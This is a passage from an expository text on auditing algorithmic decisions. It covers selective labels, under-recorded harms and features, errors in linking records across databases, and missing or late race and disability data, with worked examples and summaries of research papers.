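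*Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) proves this result and extends it to two other measures, the gaps between groups in the share of people who would repay and in how often the decision matches the outcome. These gaps can vary among accepted people, but a gap of zero among them doesn't guarantee a gap of zero in the population.

A lender could instead train a second model to predict how refused applicants would have behaved, and combine its predictions with the real outcomes of approved applicants. For the gap in repayment rates, Valdrighi and colleagues derive the resulting error exactly:

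observed gap = true gap + (r_B × e_B − r_A × e_A)

Here r is the share of a group that the lender refuses, and e is how much the second model overestimates repayment, on average, among those refused. Suppose 60% of each group would repay, so the true gap is zero. The second model underestimates repayment by 10 percentage points among refused people in both groups, but the lender refuses 30% of group A and 60% of group B. The observed gap is then (0.6 × −10) − (0.3 × −10), or −3 points. Group B looks less creditworthy because more of its outcomes are predictions, even though the second model is equally wrong about refused people in both groups.

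An overestimate of 10 points would have made group B look more creditworthy instead. Since nobody observes e, the lender cannot know the direction of this bias without other evidence about refused applicants.

Valdrighi and colleagues try to limit e by giving extra weight to previously accepted people who resemble the refused ones. Their guarantee assumes overlap, meaning that every kind of applicant the lender might now refuse had some chance of approval under an earlier policy. It also assumes that outcomes are missing at random, given the information the lender records. To satisfy overlap, a lender has to approve some people it considers bad risks, which costs money. In bail decisions, a court has to release some people it expects to reoffend.

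They tested the method in simulations based on credit scores, US criminal-justice data and a Brazilian school exam. Because they generated the outcomes themselves, they could measure the true gap. In the lending simulation, three existing algorithms that tried to limit disparity using data only on accepted people had true gaps of 30 to 41 points, little better overall than the 38-point gap of an algorithm that ignored fairness. The new method reduced the gap to 3 points, but its total reward was about a quarter lower than when fairness was ignored. In the school simulation, no method reached the target of 5 points, and the new one had a gap of 12.

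One version broke the overlap assumption by never accepting people below a certain estimated chance of approval. It did nearly as well in lending, with a gap of 5 points, which suggests the method can tolerate some violation of the assumption. But the simulations don't test what happens when a real decision-maker relies on information that the dataset lacks.

### When the missing outcomes don't matter

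Such hidden information is central to *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (Liu, Molinari and Velez, 2026), which studies whether a lender or court could replace its algorithm with one that is at least as accurate for both groups and treats them more equally. This question matters under US employment law, for example, because an employer may have to abandon a selection procedure if a less discriminatory one would serve its purposes.

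If outcomes are missing at random and there is overlap, an analyst can estimate the available trade-offs between fairness and accuracy by weighting each approved person by one divided by the approval rate for people like them. For example, if the lender approved a fifth of applicants with a particular record, each approved applicant with that record counts as five.

The method can fail if loan officers used what Liu and colleagues call "soft information", such as impressions from an interview or documents never entered in the database. Suppose officers are good at noticing unreliable applicants whose files look fine. Approved applicants will then repay more often than refused applicants with identical files would have, and weighting will make the refused applicants look more creditworthy than they are. If officers instead refuse people because of an accent that has nothing to do with repayment,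 the approved and refused applicants may be equally creditworthy, in which case weighting will work. The recorded data look the same in both situations.

Without any assumption about why people were refused, the analyst can find only a range of possible trade-offs between accuracy and fairness. Yet Liu and colleagues show that this range can be enough to reject an algorithm. They consider outcomes with two values and measure accuracy by the share of wrong decisions. They measure unfairness by the gap in approval rates, which is known because it doesn't depend on anyone's repayment. The analyst then assumes that everyone without a recorded outcome would have behaved as the current algorithm predicts, because this assumption makes the current algorithm hardest to beat.

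If an alternative still makes fewer mistakes in both groups without widening the approval gap, it does so whatever the missing outcomes are. A regulator could therefore show that a better algorithm exists without learning how any refused applicant would have behaved. The proof needs some recorded repayments and defaults for every type of applicant, so it doesn't cover a lender that never approves anyone below a fixed score. The October 2026 draft contains the theory; applications to real data are still in progress.

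### Injuries that miss the database

Sometimes the outcome happens and the person knows about it, but the institution doesn't. Sabbath, Boden and colleagues (2016), in *Obscured by administrative data?*, looked for racial differences in how often this happens by comparing two sources on the same hospital workers. In September 2012 they randomly sampled 2,000 nurses and patient-care associates, who do lower-paid care work, at two Boston-area hospitals. About 80% responded, and the analysis included 1,568 of them.

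The survey asked workers whether they had had an injury at work in the past 12 months that led to medical advice, treatment or lost time. The researchers then checked the hospital's database for an injury of comparable severity to each worker during the same year. The survey found 244 injured workers and the database contained 126.

| | White workers | Black workers | Hispanic workers |
|---|---|---|---|
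| Number in the study | 1,266 | 131 | 64 |
| Injured according to the survey | 14% | 27% | 20% |
| Injured according to the database | 7% | 12% | 11% |
| Injured according to the survey only | 9% | 16% | 14% |

Sabbath and colleagues compared the groups' odds of injury (the number of injured workers divided by the number of uninjured ones), adjusting for differences such as age, immigration status, financial distress, job and hospital. In the survey, Black workers' odds were 1.91 times those of white workers (95% confidence interval 1.04 to 3.49). In the database, they were 1.22 times those of white workers (0.54 to 2.77). An analyst with only the database would have found no clear racial difference.

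The paper concludes that the database may miss more injuries among Black workers and so hide part of the disparity, but its figures support this less strongly than the two odds ratios suggest. The 16% and 9% in the last row are shares of all workers, and Black workers were injured more often. Dividing these percentages by the share of each group that reported an injury in the survey gives about 59% for Black workers and 64% for white workers. By that calculation, an injury that a Black worker described in the survey was no more likely to be missing from the database than one a white worker described.

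Other evidence from the survey does support the paper's conclusion. 75% of injured white workers said they had reported an injury, compared with 66% of injured Black workers, but the confidence intervals are wide and overlap heavily. Halving the number of recorded injuries also makes a real disparity harder to detect, even if the database misses the same fraction in each group. The study is good evidence that the database missed many injuries, but weaker evidence that it missed more among Black workers.

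When harms are recorded only if people report them, the ratio rule implies that a group with less access to the reporting system, or more to fear from using it, will look safer relative to other groups than it is. If a group suffers more harm but there is no independent evidence of how often its members report it, the direction of the bias is unknown.

### A zero that means nobody looked

Contact with institutions also determines what data a model has about a person before it makes a decision. US government records often include medical claims by people on Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people with low incomes, but omit those of people with private insurance. Akpinar, Lipton and Chouldechova (2024), in *The Impact of Differential Feature Under-reporting on Algorithmic Fairness*, study what happens when a model's inputs, or features, are less complete for one group than for another.

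Suppose two mothers have each had three stays in a psychiatric hospital. The county's file might show 3 for the mother on Medicaid and 0 for the mother with private insurance. Her 0 looks the same as the 0 of someone who never had a stay. Most methods for handling missing data require the analyst to know which values are missing, and here the analyst doesn't.

During training, the false zeros make hospital stays look less informative than they are, so the model gives stays less weight and relies more on other features that tend to accompany them. When the model later scores a person with a false zero, it also misses that person's hospital stays. Akpinar and colleagues prove, for a simple linear model, that these two effects together can make the less-recorded group appear among the highest scores too rarely or too often.

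A group with under-recorded data is selected less often when risk factors tend to occur together, but it can be selected more often when one factor takes the place of another. For example, visits to a paediatrician and to an internist may both indicate poor health, but few patients make both because paediatricians treat children and internists treat adults. In experiments with census and criminal-justice data, the group with missing information was usually selected less often, as expected. Replacing some women's working hours with zeros led the model to select fewer women as high earners, and doing the same to men led it to select fewer men.

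They also used birth records from a US county to predict which children the authorities would remove from their families within three years. They trained one model on the original data and a second after setting the behavioural-health features to zero for every mother without Medicaid. At overall selection rates below 10%, the second model selected Medicaid families about 10% more often than the first. The full effect of missing private records could be larger, since the original data already lacked many of them.

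Deleting the behavioural-health features reversed the disparity between Medicaid and other families, and it substantially increased the selection of Black families when the model selected fewer than about 7% of families overall. Akpinar and colleagues propose a correction that reduced disparities in the criminal-justice experiment with almost no loss of accuracy. The correction requires estimating how often values are missing in each group, and that estimate assumes they are missing at random within the group.

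### Families with thick files

The same imbalance is more serious when a high score can lead to an investigation. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania uses the Allegheny Family Screening Tool to help decide which reports of child maltreatment to investigate. The political scientist Virginia Eubanks, whom Akpinar and colleagues quote, wrote in 2018 that the tool "unfairly targets low-income families for child welfare scrutiny" because it relies on data about people who use public services. The county's files record a parent's therapy if it is publicly funded, but not if the parent pays for it privately.

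Researchers have criticised similar tools on other grounds. *Beyond Predictive Algorithms in Child Welfare* (2024) says that public-sector data is collected poorly and inconsistently, and that a successful outcome is hard to define because a family's life can stabilise and fall apart several times. *Potential Biased Outcomes on Child Welfare and Racial Minorities in New Zealand* (2023) warns that predictive models could make Māori even more over-represented in the child-welfare system and create a cycle of bias.

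The New Zealand paper also contains the main argument for such tools, which is that there is some evidence that an accurate and carefully developed model can control these biases better. A defender of the Allegheny tool could add that without it, staff would still have to decide which reports to investigate, and the imbalance would remain if they relied on the same files. In the birth-data experiment, removing the disputed information increased the selection of Black families, which a defender could also cite. Over-selection also isn't always harmful. The experiment imitated Hello Baby, a separate Allegheny programme that offers families voluntary support.

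None of these arguments shows whether the screening tool's scores match real differences in danger to children. Confirmed maltreatment and removals both depend on official attention, so finding more of them among high-scoring families would not settle the question. Suppose 1,000 families are in close contact with public agencies and 1,000 have little contact, and a child suffers serious harm in 50 families in each group. Officials learn of 40 cases in the first group and 20 in the second. The measured rates are 4% and 2%, so a model trained on those records will associate close contact with double the risk. Like the benefits tool, it can then pass a test on new files from the same offices.

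*The Progression of Disparities within the Criminal Justice System* (2023) finds a similar problem in tools that predict reoffending. When police enforce the law more heavily against one group, those tools can be biased in a way that a check based only on arrests can't detect. Child welfare also has selective labels, because officials learn most about the families they decide to investigate.

In the example, both measured rates are below the true rate of 5%. Families in close contact are over-recorded only in comparison with the others. Their measured rate can rise above the true rate if officials record harm that didn't happen. Suppose that, as well as the 40 real cases they record, officials wrongly record maltreatment in 30 of the 950 families where no child was harmed. The measured rate is then 7%.

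If officials had found only 20 of the 50 real cases and made the same 30 false records, the measured rate would be the correct 5%, even though most of the recorded families had done nothing wrong and most of the harmed children were missing from the data. A measured rate is too high when false records outnumber missed cases and too low when the reverse is true. To find out which applies, a monitor has to check families both with and without a recorded case against a source outside the agency, such as hospital records of children's injuries.

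## Joining decisions to outcomes held in other records

To check an agency's records against an outside source, a monitor has to work out which records belong to the same person. This is called record linkage. A benefits agency knows whose payment it stopped, but if that claimant later loses a flat, goes to hospital, finds a job or dies, the evidence is in a court register, a hospital database, a tax file or a death register. Linking these files is simple if they all give each person the same correct identity number. Where the number is missing, or the law stops agencies from sharing it, the linker has to use names, dates of birth and addresses. Several people can share these details, clerks mistype them, and people change their surnames and move house.

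### Scoring a pair of records

The simplest method is a fixed rule, such as joining two records if the surname, date of birth and postcode all agree. According to *Challenges in administrative data linkage for research*, such rules seldom join records of different people but tend to miss records of the same person, because one typing error or blank field can prevent a match. Probabilistic linkage instead scores the evidence that two records belong to the same person.

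Suppose the agency stopped 1,000 payments last year and the court register lists 5,000 evictions. The linker starts by cleaning both files. *Probabilistic record linkage* (Sayers, Ben-Shlomo and colleagues, 2015) lists the usual steps: putting names in the same case, removing punctuation and titles, recognising nicknames, using one date format, and checking for swapped days and months or placeholder dates such as 1 January 1900. Some software also converts names into codes for how they sound, so that "Steel" and "Steele" get the same code. The best-known codes were designed for anglicised names and may work less well for others.

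The linker then decides which pairs to compare. A computer can handle the 5 million possible pairs from these two files, but two national files would produce far too many. Linkers therefore use blocking, which means comparing only records that already agree on a field, such as date of birth. A true pair that disagrees on that field never gets a score, so a careful linker repeats the process with a different field.

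Most scoring follows a framework that Fellegi and Sunter published in 1969. For each field, m is the probability that two records of the same person agree, and u is the probability that records of two different people agree by chance. The field adds one of two weights to the pair's score:

if the field agrees: log₂(m / u)

if the field disagrees: log₂((1 − m) / (1 − u))

Each additional point doubles the odds that the records belong to one person. The table gives illustrative values for the eviction example.

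| Field | m | u | Weight if it agrees | Weight if it disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surname | 0.96 | 0.005 | +7.6 | −4.6 |
| First name | 0.96 | 0.01 | +6.6 | −4.6 |
| Year of birth | 0.98 | 0.02 | +5.6 | −5.6 |
| Postcode | 0.80 | 0.001 | +9.6 | −2.3 |

If all four fields agree, the pair scores 29.4. Whether a score is high enough depends on how rare true pairs are. If 100 of the 1,000 claimants each appear once in the register, one pair in 50,000 is true. A pair therefore needs 15.6 points to be as likely true as false, since 2 to the power of 15.6 is about 50,000. Suppose the linker sets the threshold at 19, where a pair is about 91% likely to be true.

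Suppose an evicted claimant has married, and only the court has her new surname. Her two records score −4.6 + 6.6 + 5.6 + 9.6 = 17.2. Two records with this score are about 75% likely to belong to the same person, but the linker does not join them. If she kept her surname but the two files have different postcodes, the score is 17.5, which is also too low to join them. If both the surname and the postcode differ, the score is about 5.

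Lowering the threshold to 17 would recover the pairs with one change, but it would also link two strangers who share a name and a year of birth and live in different places, since they score 17.5, the same as a claimant who has moved. In Fellegi and Sunter's framework, the linker can set such pairs aside as possible links. *(Almost) all of entity resolution* describes their main result, which is that for any chosen rates of false and missed matches, setting cutoffs on this kind of score leaves the fewest pairs undecided.

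Adding the weights assumes that agreement on one field is independent of agreement on another, once we know whether the two records belong to the same person. Sayers and colleagues point out that this assumption often fails, since records with the same postcode will usually have the same street. The values of u also vary from name to name. Agreement on a rare surname is stronger evidence of a match than agreement on "Smith", so a linker who takes this into account gives people with common names fewer points.

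Evictions are particularly hard to link because they force people to move. If the agency overwrites old addresses, the claimants who lost their homes are the ones whose postcodes no longer match the court's. The linker can avoid this by using the address the agency held on the day it stopped the payment.

### What missed and false matches do

Most people a monitor looks for in a register of deaths or evictions should not be in it, so a claimant whose eviction record the linker misses looks the same as one who was never evicted. If 100 of 1,000 claimants were evicted and the linker finds only 90 of them, the monitor counts the other ten as unharmed and measures an eviction rate of 9% instead of 10%.

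The ratio rule also applies to uneven linkage. If city and rural claimants lose their homes equally often, but record linkage captures 95% of the city losses and 80% of the rural ones, the measured rural rate will be about 16% lower.

A false match assigns a claimant another person's outcome. This can record a harm the claimant never suffered, but it usually shrinks the measured difference between groups that were treated differently, because the other person's outcome is unrelated to the claimant's treatment.

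Some analysts drop unlinked people instead of counting them as unharmed. *A guide to evaluating linkage quality for the analysis of linked data* (Harron, Doidge and colleagues, 2017) shows how this can create a false relationship. Suppose records are harder to link for mothers who smoke and for babies with low birthweight. The small babies who remain in the linked file are then more likely to have non-smoking mothers, so smoking can appear to protect against low birthweight.

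Linkage errors can even reverse a finding. *Sociodemographic differences in linkage error* (Randall, Brown and colleagues, 2018) cites a study of hospital admissions in which men with HIV appeared to have 0.46 times the general population's rate. After the researchers improved the linkage, the figure was 1.45. The original linkage would have seemed adequate in a report, since it had found about 88% of true pairs and correctly rejected 99.7% of false ones.

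### Children in intensive care

English hospital statistics use a fixed rule to recognise returning patients. Hagger-Johnson, Harron and colleagues (2015) tested this rule in *Data linkage errors in hospital administrative data when applying a pseudonymisation algorithm*, using a registry of 166,406 admissions to children's intensive care units in England, Scotland and Wales. Registry staff had assigned each patient a number using more information than the rule uses, including names, and had checked doubtful cases by hand. The researchers treated those numbers as correct.

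The hospital rule requires the same sex and date of birth, plus one of the following: the same National Health Service (NHS) number; the same postcode and hospital patient number; or the same postcode alone, if the NHS numbers don't conflict and the postcode isn't communal. The last option would join the records of same-sex twins at one address if one twin's NHS number were missing.

The rule missed 3,609 of 88,596 true matches (4.1%) and wrongly joined 176 of 77,810 records that should have stayed separate (0.2%). As a result, the estimated share of readmissions was 51.2% instead of 53.2%, a relative underestimate of 3.8%. In about a third of the missed matches, sex and date of birth agreed but both the NHS number and the postcode were different or missing.

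After adjustment for age, deprivation and other characteristics, Black children's odds of a missed match were 3.59 times those of white children (95% confidence interval 2.84 to 4.53). The ratio was 1.35 for Asian children and 2.38 for children in the "other" ethnic group. Younger children also had more missed matches. Children with no deprivation score, usually because their postcode was missing, had 3.1 times the odds of children from the least deprived areas. Children from the most deprived areas had slightly fewer missed matches than those from the least deprived.

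The errors behind these ratios were rare. Before adjustment, among patients with records that the rule left separate, about 2.1% of Black children and 1.1% of white children had at least one missed match. A gap of that size could affect a comparison between groups with similar readmission rates, but it could not hide a threefold difference. False matches were also more common among Black, Asian and "other" children, though that analysis included only 82 affected patients. Hagger-Johnson and colleagues expect more errors in the ordinary hospital statistics, where data quality is lower than in the registry.

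### Asking for consent

Linking records may also require permission. In a conference abstract, *Linking strategies and biases when matching cohorts to the National Pupil Database*, Downs, Setakis and colleagues (2017) compared two groups of children with records linked to English school data. One group came from the Millennium Cohort Study, which follows children from infancy and required parents to opt in. The other came from a database of young mental-health patients in south London, whose records researchers could use unless someone opted out.

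Researchers linked 82.7% of the opt-in group and 85.1% of the opt-out group. These rates are similar, but the groups differed in which children were unlinked. In the London part of the opt-in group, children from the most deprived neighbourhoods had 2.5 times the odds of being unlinked (1.18 to 5.3). In the opt-out group, the odds ratio was 1.05 (0.93 to 1.18). Black Caribbean children had three times white children's odds of being unlinked under opt-in, and about the same odds as white children under opt-out. Asian, Black African and mixed-ethnicity children had lower linkage rates in both groups.

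Downs and colleagues conclude that opt-out consent represents disadvantaged people better. Their evidence is only suggestive, because the groups they compare, a birth cohort and mental-health patients, differ in much more than how researchers obtained consent. Refusals also explain only part of the loss. Of 9,000 parents, 8,448 agreed, so about 550 children were missing because a parent didn't consent. About 1,000 more were missing because the linkage failed afterwards.

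### Deaths among mental-health patients

A south London study checked whether unequal linkage changed the conclusions. Jewell, Broadbent and colleagues (2020), in *Impact of matching error on linked mortality outcome in a data linkage*, examined 265,300 patients of a mental-health trust. NHS Digital, which did the linking, matched 93.7% of them to national records. Researchers who use the linked file assume that a patient with no death record is alive. As its standard, the study used the trust's own dates of death, which came from care teams and a weekly check against another NHS system.

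The trust recorded 30,173 deaths, and 1,116 of those patients (3.7%) were unmatched. Black patients' adjusted odds of a match were 0.70 times those of white patients, and Asian patients' were 0.78 times. The raw match rates were much closer, at 93.3% for Black patients and 94.7% for white patients. If the same gap held among patients who died, it would shift a comparison of death rates between Black and white patients by only about 1.4%.

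The main results barely changed. Patients with schizophrenia had 1.08 times the odds of death (1.01 to 1.15) with the trust's dates and 1.05 times (0.98 to 1.13) with the linked data, though the second estimate is not statistically significant. Jewell and colleagues didn't look for false matches. Their standard may also share some of the linkage's gaps, since a patient with wrong details in the trust's file could be hard to find in either NHS system.

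### Which groups drop out

Beyond these British studies, the evidence on whether minorities have lower linkage rates is mixed. In *Data Linkage*, Bohensky, Jolley and colleagues (2010) reviewed 33 studies that compared linked and unlinked records. Of the fourteen that looked at ethnicity, seven found lower linkage rates for minorities and five found no difference. In one Australian study, Australian-born mothers had the lower rate because more of them used private hospitals, which didn't record mothers' full names. In the remaining study, the result depended on the linkage method.

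Other patterns were more consistent. Nine of eleven studies found lower linkage among people with lower incomes or less education, and 13 of 14 found differences between hospitals or regions. In one Canadian comparison, community mental-health agencies misidentified about 22% of patients by their code, while psychiatric hospitals misidentified 0.5%. Linkage therefore depends heavily on which office recorded a person's details, so a group that uses different services in two places can have a low linkage rate in one and a high rate in the other.

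English birth records show the reverse pattern. Coathup, Macfarlane and Quigley (2020), in *Linkage of maternity hospital episode statistics birth records to birth registration*, studied 1.17 million births in 2005 and 2006. About 92% linked to a hospital birth record, and the unlinked babies more often were white and had unmarried mothers. But 88,471 of the 96,219 unlinked babies had a hospital identity number and lacked only a corresponding birth record, so most of these cases may have occurred because no hospital created the record, not because the linkage failed to recognise the baby.

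Randall and colleagues avoided this ambiguity by looking for repeat visits within four large Australian hospital and emergency datasets, where specialist linkage units had already established which records belonged to the same person. Linkage was worse for younger people in all four datasets, and for people in remote areas in three. In Western Australia's hospital data, it found 89.6% of true pairs for remote residents, compared with 96.3% for residents of major cities. Linkage was worse for poorer people in Western Australia's hospital data but better for them in New South Wales's. Admission rates calculated from the linked data were still close to the correct ones for nearly every group.

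The newest comparison, *Evaluation of the Accuracy of Probabilistic Record Linkage Across Sociodemographic Categories* (Barboi, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026), used 62,000 pairs of Indiana records that reviewers had checked by hand. For Asian, Black and white patients, linkage was worse in newborn-screening data than in a statewide health network's data, which again suggests that the source of the records affects linkage. The paper gives two different figures for the lowest share of true pairs found in any racial group, 85% in the abstract and 58% in the results section. It assigned a pair to a racial group only if both records listed the same race, which leaves out people with incomplete files.

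### Estimating what a decision caused

A monitor may want to know how many evictions the stopped payments caused. Suppose 14% of claimants lose their homes if the agency stops their payments and 4% would do so otherwise, a true effect of 10 percentage points. A housing file records for every resident whether they lost their home, and 15% of the links between claimants and that file are wrong. Those claimants carry strangers' outcomes, which on average are the same whether or not the agency stopped the claimant's payment. They contribute nothing to the difference, so the estimate is 8.5 points:

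estimated effect = (1 − share of wrong links) × true effect

Slawski (2025), in *Causal Secondary Analysis of Linked Data in the Presence of Mismatch Error*, derives this formula for when one file contains outcomes, the other contains decisions and background characteristics, and wrong links are equally likely for everyone. If the linker instead adds background characteristics to a file that already contains both decisions and outcomes, the error can go in either direction.

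Estimates can still be biased when only the links known to be correct are kept. In a simulation with a true treatment effect of 3 and a third of the links wrong, ignoring the errors put the estimate off by 1.2 to 1.3 when outcomes were in a separate file. Using only correct links still left it off by about 0.5, because the people with wrong links were those on whom the treatment had the largest effect. Slawski's corrections, which estimate how likely each link is to be wrong, reduced the error to 0.03 or less.

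Linkage errors can also do little damage. Slawski took real data on weight gain after quitting smoking, where the estimated effect was about 3.4 kg, and scrambled roughly 15% of the links to people's background characteristics. Ignoring the errors gave estimates of 3.3 to 3.4 kg, and using only the correct links gave estimates of 3.5 to 3.6 kg.

Robach, Hof and colleagues (2026) explain in *Causal Record Linkage* why a stricter threshold can make an estimate worse. The stricter threshold removes false links, but the people who remain have unusual details, because someone with a common combination of age, ethnicity and address is hard to identify with confidence. This may help explain the mixed findings on minorities, whose records may be less complete but whose details are sometimes more distinctive.

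One test used data from a study of women's health in which identity numbers revealed the true links. Among correctly linked women, starting physical activity lowered a hormone by about 18 units. With a moderately strict cutoff for accepting links, about 10% of links were false, and most methods that adjusted for the women's characteristics gave estimates within 10 units of the correctly linked result. With a very strict cutoff, the estimate was wrongly an increase of 15 units.

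An analyst can correct for this selection by modelling outcomes among the linked people and applying the model to everyone in the original file. This requires that few links are false and that the linked group still includes people of every kind. Robach and colleagues recommend running the linkage at many cutoffs, estimating the share of false links at each, and comparing the linked people with the original population. If no cutoff gives both few false links and a reasonably representative group, they advise abandoning the analysis.

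Both papers assume that, among people with the same background characteristics, the decision doesn't affect who gets linked. A stopped payment could easily break this assumption by forcing people to move. Suppose the monitor uses the court register again, and the linker finds 90% of evictions among claimants whose payments continued but only 70% among those whose payments stopped. The measured rates are 3.6% and 9.8%, so the effect appears to be 6.2 percentage points instead of 10. No correction based on characteristics recorded before the decision would detect this.

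### What a linkage provider should report

To protect privacy, a separate organisation often links the records and removes the names before an analyst sees the file, so the analyst can't check the links. Coathup and colleagues note that such organisations typically publish their methods but not the results of their quality checks. Analysts don't always report what they know about the linkage either. *Research using population-based administration data integrated with longitudinal data in child protection* found that only three of 30 studies described their linkage in enough detail. Population Data BC, a Canadian linkage agency, has developed a standard report for its users, which Zhao, Jarrett and colleagues (2022) describe in *A proposed approach for standardized reporting of data linkage processes and results*.

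For the benefits agency's monitor, a useful report would contain:

- how often each identifier is missing in each file, by district and other relevant groups;
- the cleaning steps, the fields used for blocking, and the rules or threshold for accepting a link;
- rates of missed and false matches in each group, from a random sample of pairs that someone has checked against better information;
- the score or rule behind each link, which reveals no names and lets the monitor repeat the analysis with a different threshold;
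- separate counts of people who opted out, people the linker couldn't identify, and people it identified but who had no recorded outcome.

The separate counts matter most for deaths and evictions. Harron and colleagues warn that comparing linked with unlinked people is uninformative when only some of them should appear in the register, because people who died differ from people who didn't. In the south London study, NHS Digital avoided this problem by looking for each patient in a national list that should include everyone before searching for a death record. Patients missing from the list had either failed to link or opted out, and those on the list with no death record were probably alive.

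The report needs to include error rates for each group because missed links can be concentrated in some groups even when the overall rate is good. Harron and colleagues checked a linkage of mothers' and babies' hospital records that had found 98.7% of true pairs. Of the babies it failed to link, 30% had a medical condition such as an infection or a congenital anomaly, compared with 9% of those it linked correctly.

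A monitor who never sees the names can most easily check the linkage by repeating the analysis with a different matching threshold. If the gap between rural and city eviction rates changes sharply, the finding depends on how the records were linked. A stable gap is weaker evidence that the finding is right, because a lower threshold adds false matches as it recovers missed ones, and the two effects can cancel out.

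## Audits without complete race, sex or disability data

Even with a perfectly linked file, an auditor can't tell whether the benefits tool treats disabled claimants worse unless the file records who is disabled. A group's harm rate is the number of harmed people in the group divided by the number of people in it. The auditor can't count a claimant with no recorded disability status in either number, so they usually have to drop that claimant from the comparison.

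Suppose the tool scores 1,000 disabled claimants and 4,000 others, and the agency asks about disability on a form that arrives some months into a claim. In general, 80% of people complete the form, but only 40% of disabled claimants who have wrongly lost a payment do.

| | Disabled | Not disabled |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 4,000 |
| Wrongful stops | 120 | 240 |
| True rate | 12% | 6% |
| People with a label | 752 | 3,200 |
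| Wrongful stops with a label | 48 | 192 |
| Measured rate | 6.4% | 6.0% |

The gap shrinks from 6 percentage points to less than half a point, although 79% of claimants have a label. As with the survey, the measured rate would have been correct if harm had made no difference to who answered. The ratio rule for unrecorded harm doesn't apply here, because a missing label removes a person from the headcount as well as from the harm count:

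measured rate = true rate × (share of harmed members with a label / share of all members with a label)

For disabled claimants, that is 12% × 40% / 75.2%, or 6.4%.

### Race recorded late

Demographic data can also be recorded only after an audit is over. *Bias Delayed is Bias Denied?* (Gosciak, Koenecke and colleagues, 2025) studied this in records from more than 1,000 primary-care practices across all 50 US states. The database adds a dated entry whenever a patient's file changes and keeps the old ones, so the researchers could reconstruct what an auditor would have seen at any earlier time. They included 5,310,700 adults whose race or ethnicity was eventually recorded in a classifiable form.

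They measured how long each patient's race took to appear in the database. They counted from when the patient's date of birth first appeared, or from when the practice first recorded any patient's race if that came later. These dates show when information reached the company that supplies the database, so slow data transfer accounts for some of the delay, which an outside auditor would also face.

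More than 73% of patients had some delay in the recording of their race, and over half had a delay of at least 60 days. Race tended to be recorded later for white, Black and Asian patients than for Native American and Pacific Islander patients. White patients made up 81% of those with a delay and 77% of those without one, while Hispanic patients made up 10% and 14%. Late recording therefore didn't simply follow minority status. Patients with delays were older and less healthy, and they made more visits on average, so more contact with doctors didn't mean earlier recording.

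The researchers couldn't ask the practices why this happened, but they found that delays were strongly related to the records software a practice used. Ignoring each patient's first dated entry reduced the share with a delay by about 20 percentage points, which suggests that incomplete registration at a first visit explains only part of the problem.

To measure the effect on audits, Gosciak and colleagues studied 1,776,729 patients from the first quarter of 2018. Only 59% had a recorded race just after the quarter ended. For each racial group, they calculated the rates of three diagnoses, two procedures and a diabetes blood test, then repeated the calculation as more labels arrived. They held the health data fixed, so any change in the rates came from the labels.

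Nationally, the early rates were off by 2.15 points on average, and nearly all were too low because the missing patients were sicker. The early rate of diabetes testing among Hispanic patients was 5.6 points too low. Gaps between groups were more accurate than the rates because similar errors partly cancelled out. For the diabetes test, group rates were off by 4.8 points on average, while gaps between two groups were off by 1.3 points.

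The errors were less predictable in smaller areas. In 37 states, the average error in a group's rate was at least as large as the national average error. Early data for Arkansas showed almost no difference in diagnosed hypertension between Hispanic patients and Asian or Pacific Islander patients, but the data available three years later for the same quarter showed a gap of more than 5 points. Within individual practices, 13% of the estimates were wrong by over 10 points, probably in some cases because a practice may have only a few patients in a group.

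After three years, nearly everyone in the study had a label and the average error was below 0.1 points. But the study leaves out about 11% of patients, whose race never became available, so even its final figures may be biased. Auditors who wait three years may also find that the tool has already changed.

### Guessing race from names and addresses

An auditor without race data can estimate race from other information. A common US method starts with the racial make-up of people with a given surname, then adjusts it for where the person lives. Suppose 60% of people with a certain surname are white and 40% are Black, and a neighbourhood is home to 1 in 10,000 of the country's white residents and 4 in 10,000 of its Black residents. Multiplying the surname shares by the neighbourhood figures gives 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 for white and 0.4 × 4 = 1.6 for Black, so a resident with that surname has a 1.6 /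 2.2, or 73%, chance of being Black. The auditor then includes this person in both groups, with a weight of 0.73 in the Black group and 0.27 in the white group.

Gosciak and colleagues tested a version that also uses first names. It brought the early estimates of each group's rates closer to the final ones for all six health measures, but significantly reduced the errors in the gaps between groups for only three. The method identified some groups much better than others: given one Hispanic and one non-Hispanic patient, it assigned the Hispanic patient the higher probability of being Hispanic about 94% of the time, while the equivalent figure for Native American patients was 68%. It also often overestimated rates for minority groups but never for white patients. When only one group's rate is wrong, the estimated gap is wrong by the same amount.

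Better predictions of race wouldn't necessarily solve this, because the method assumes that people with the same name and address have the same risk whatever their race. Suppose the benefits agency knows how many wrongful stops occurred in each of two districts, and the census shows who lives there:

| | District 1 | District 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Black claimants | 900 | 100 |
| White claimants | 100 | 900 |
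| Wrongful stops | 140 | 60 |

Weighting each wrongful stop by the district's racial make-up gives a rate of 13.2% for Black claimants and 6.8% for white claimants, a gap of 6.4 points. But these figures would be the same if the tool wrongly stopped 15% of Black claimants and 5% of white claimants in both districts, a gap of 10 points. The proxy would then miss over a third of the gap, because it assigns Black and white claimants in the same district the same risk of a wrongful stop.

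The figures also fit much more extreme possibilities. If every wrongful stop affected a Black claimant, the gap would be 20 points. If all 100 white claimants in District 1 and 60 in District 2 lost their payments, the rate for white claimants would be 12 points higher than the rate for Black claimants. In *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination*, Kallus, Mao and Zhou (2022) prove that when outcomes and race are in separate datasets connected only by proxies, the data determine the exact disparity only if the proxies perfectly predict either the group or the outcome. Otherwise there is a range of possible disparities, and they show how to calculate the narrowest range that the data support.

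Better proxies or a justified limit on how much risk differs between neighbours would narrow that range. The agency could also ask a random sample of claimants in each district for their race. If most of them answered, the agency could see directly whether Black and white neighbours fare differently.

Some companies want to compare outcomes by race without building a file of everyone's estimated race. *Privacy-Preserving Race/Ethnicity Estimation for Algorithmic Bias Measurement in the U.S.* (Badrinarayanan, Osoba and colleagues, 2024) describes LinkedIn's method, which combines estimates from surnames and locations with a small survey in which members reported their own race. The method uses secure two-party computation, which lets two parties calculate a joint result without showing each other their data. It also uses differential privacy, which adds random noise so that the published result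 reveals very little about any one person.

These protections limit what an analyst can learn about individuals, but they don't make the underlying estimates more accurate. The noise matters most for small groups, whose rates are already hard to measure. The survey can help correct the proxy, although people who volunteer their race may differ from those who don't.

### New York's hiring audits

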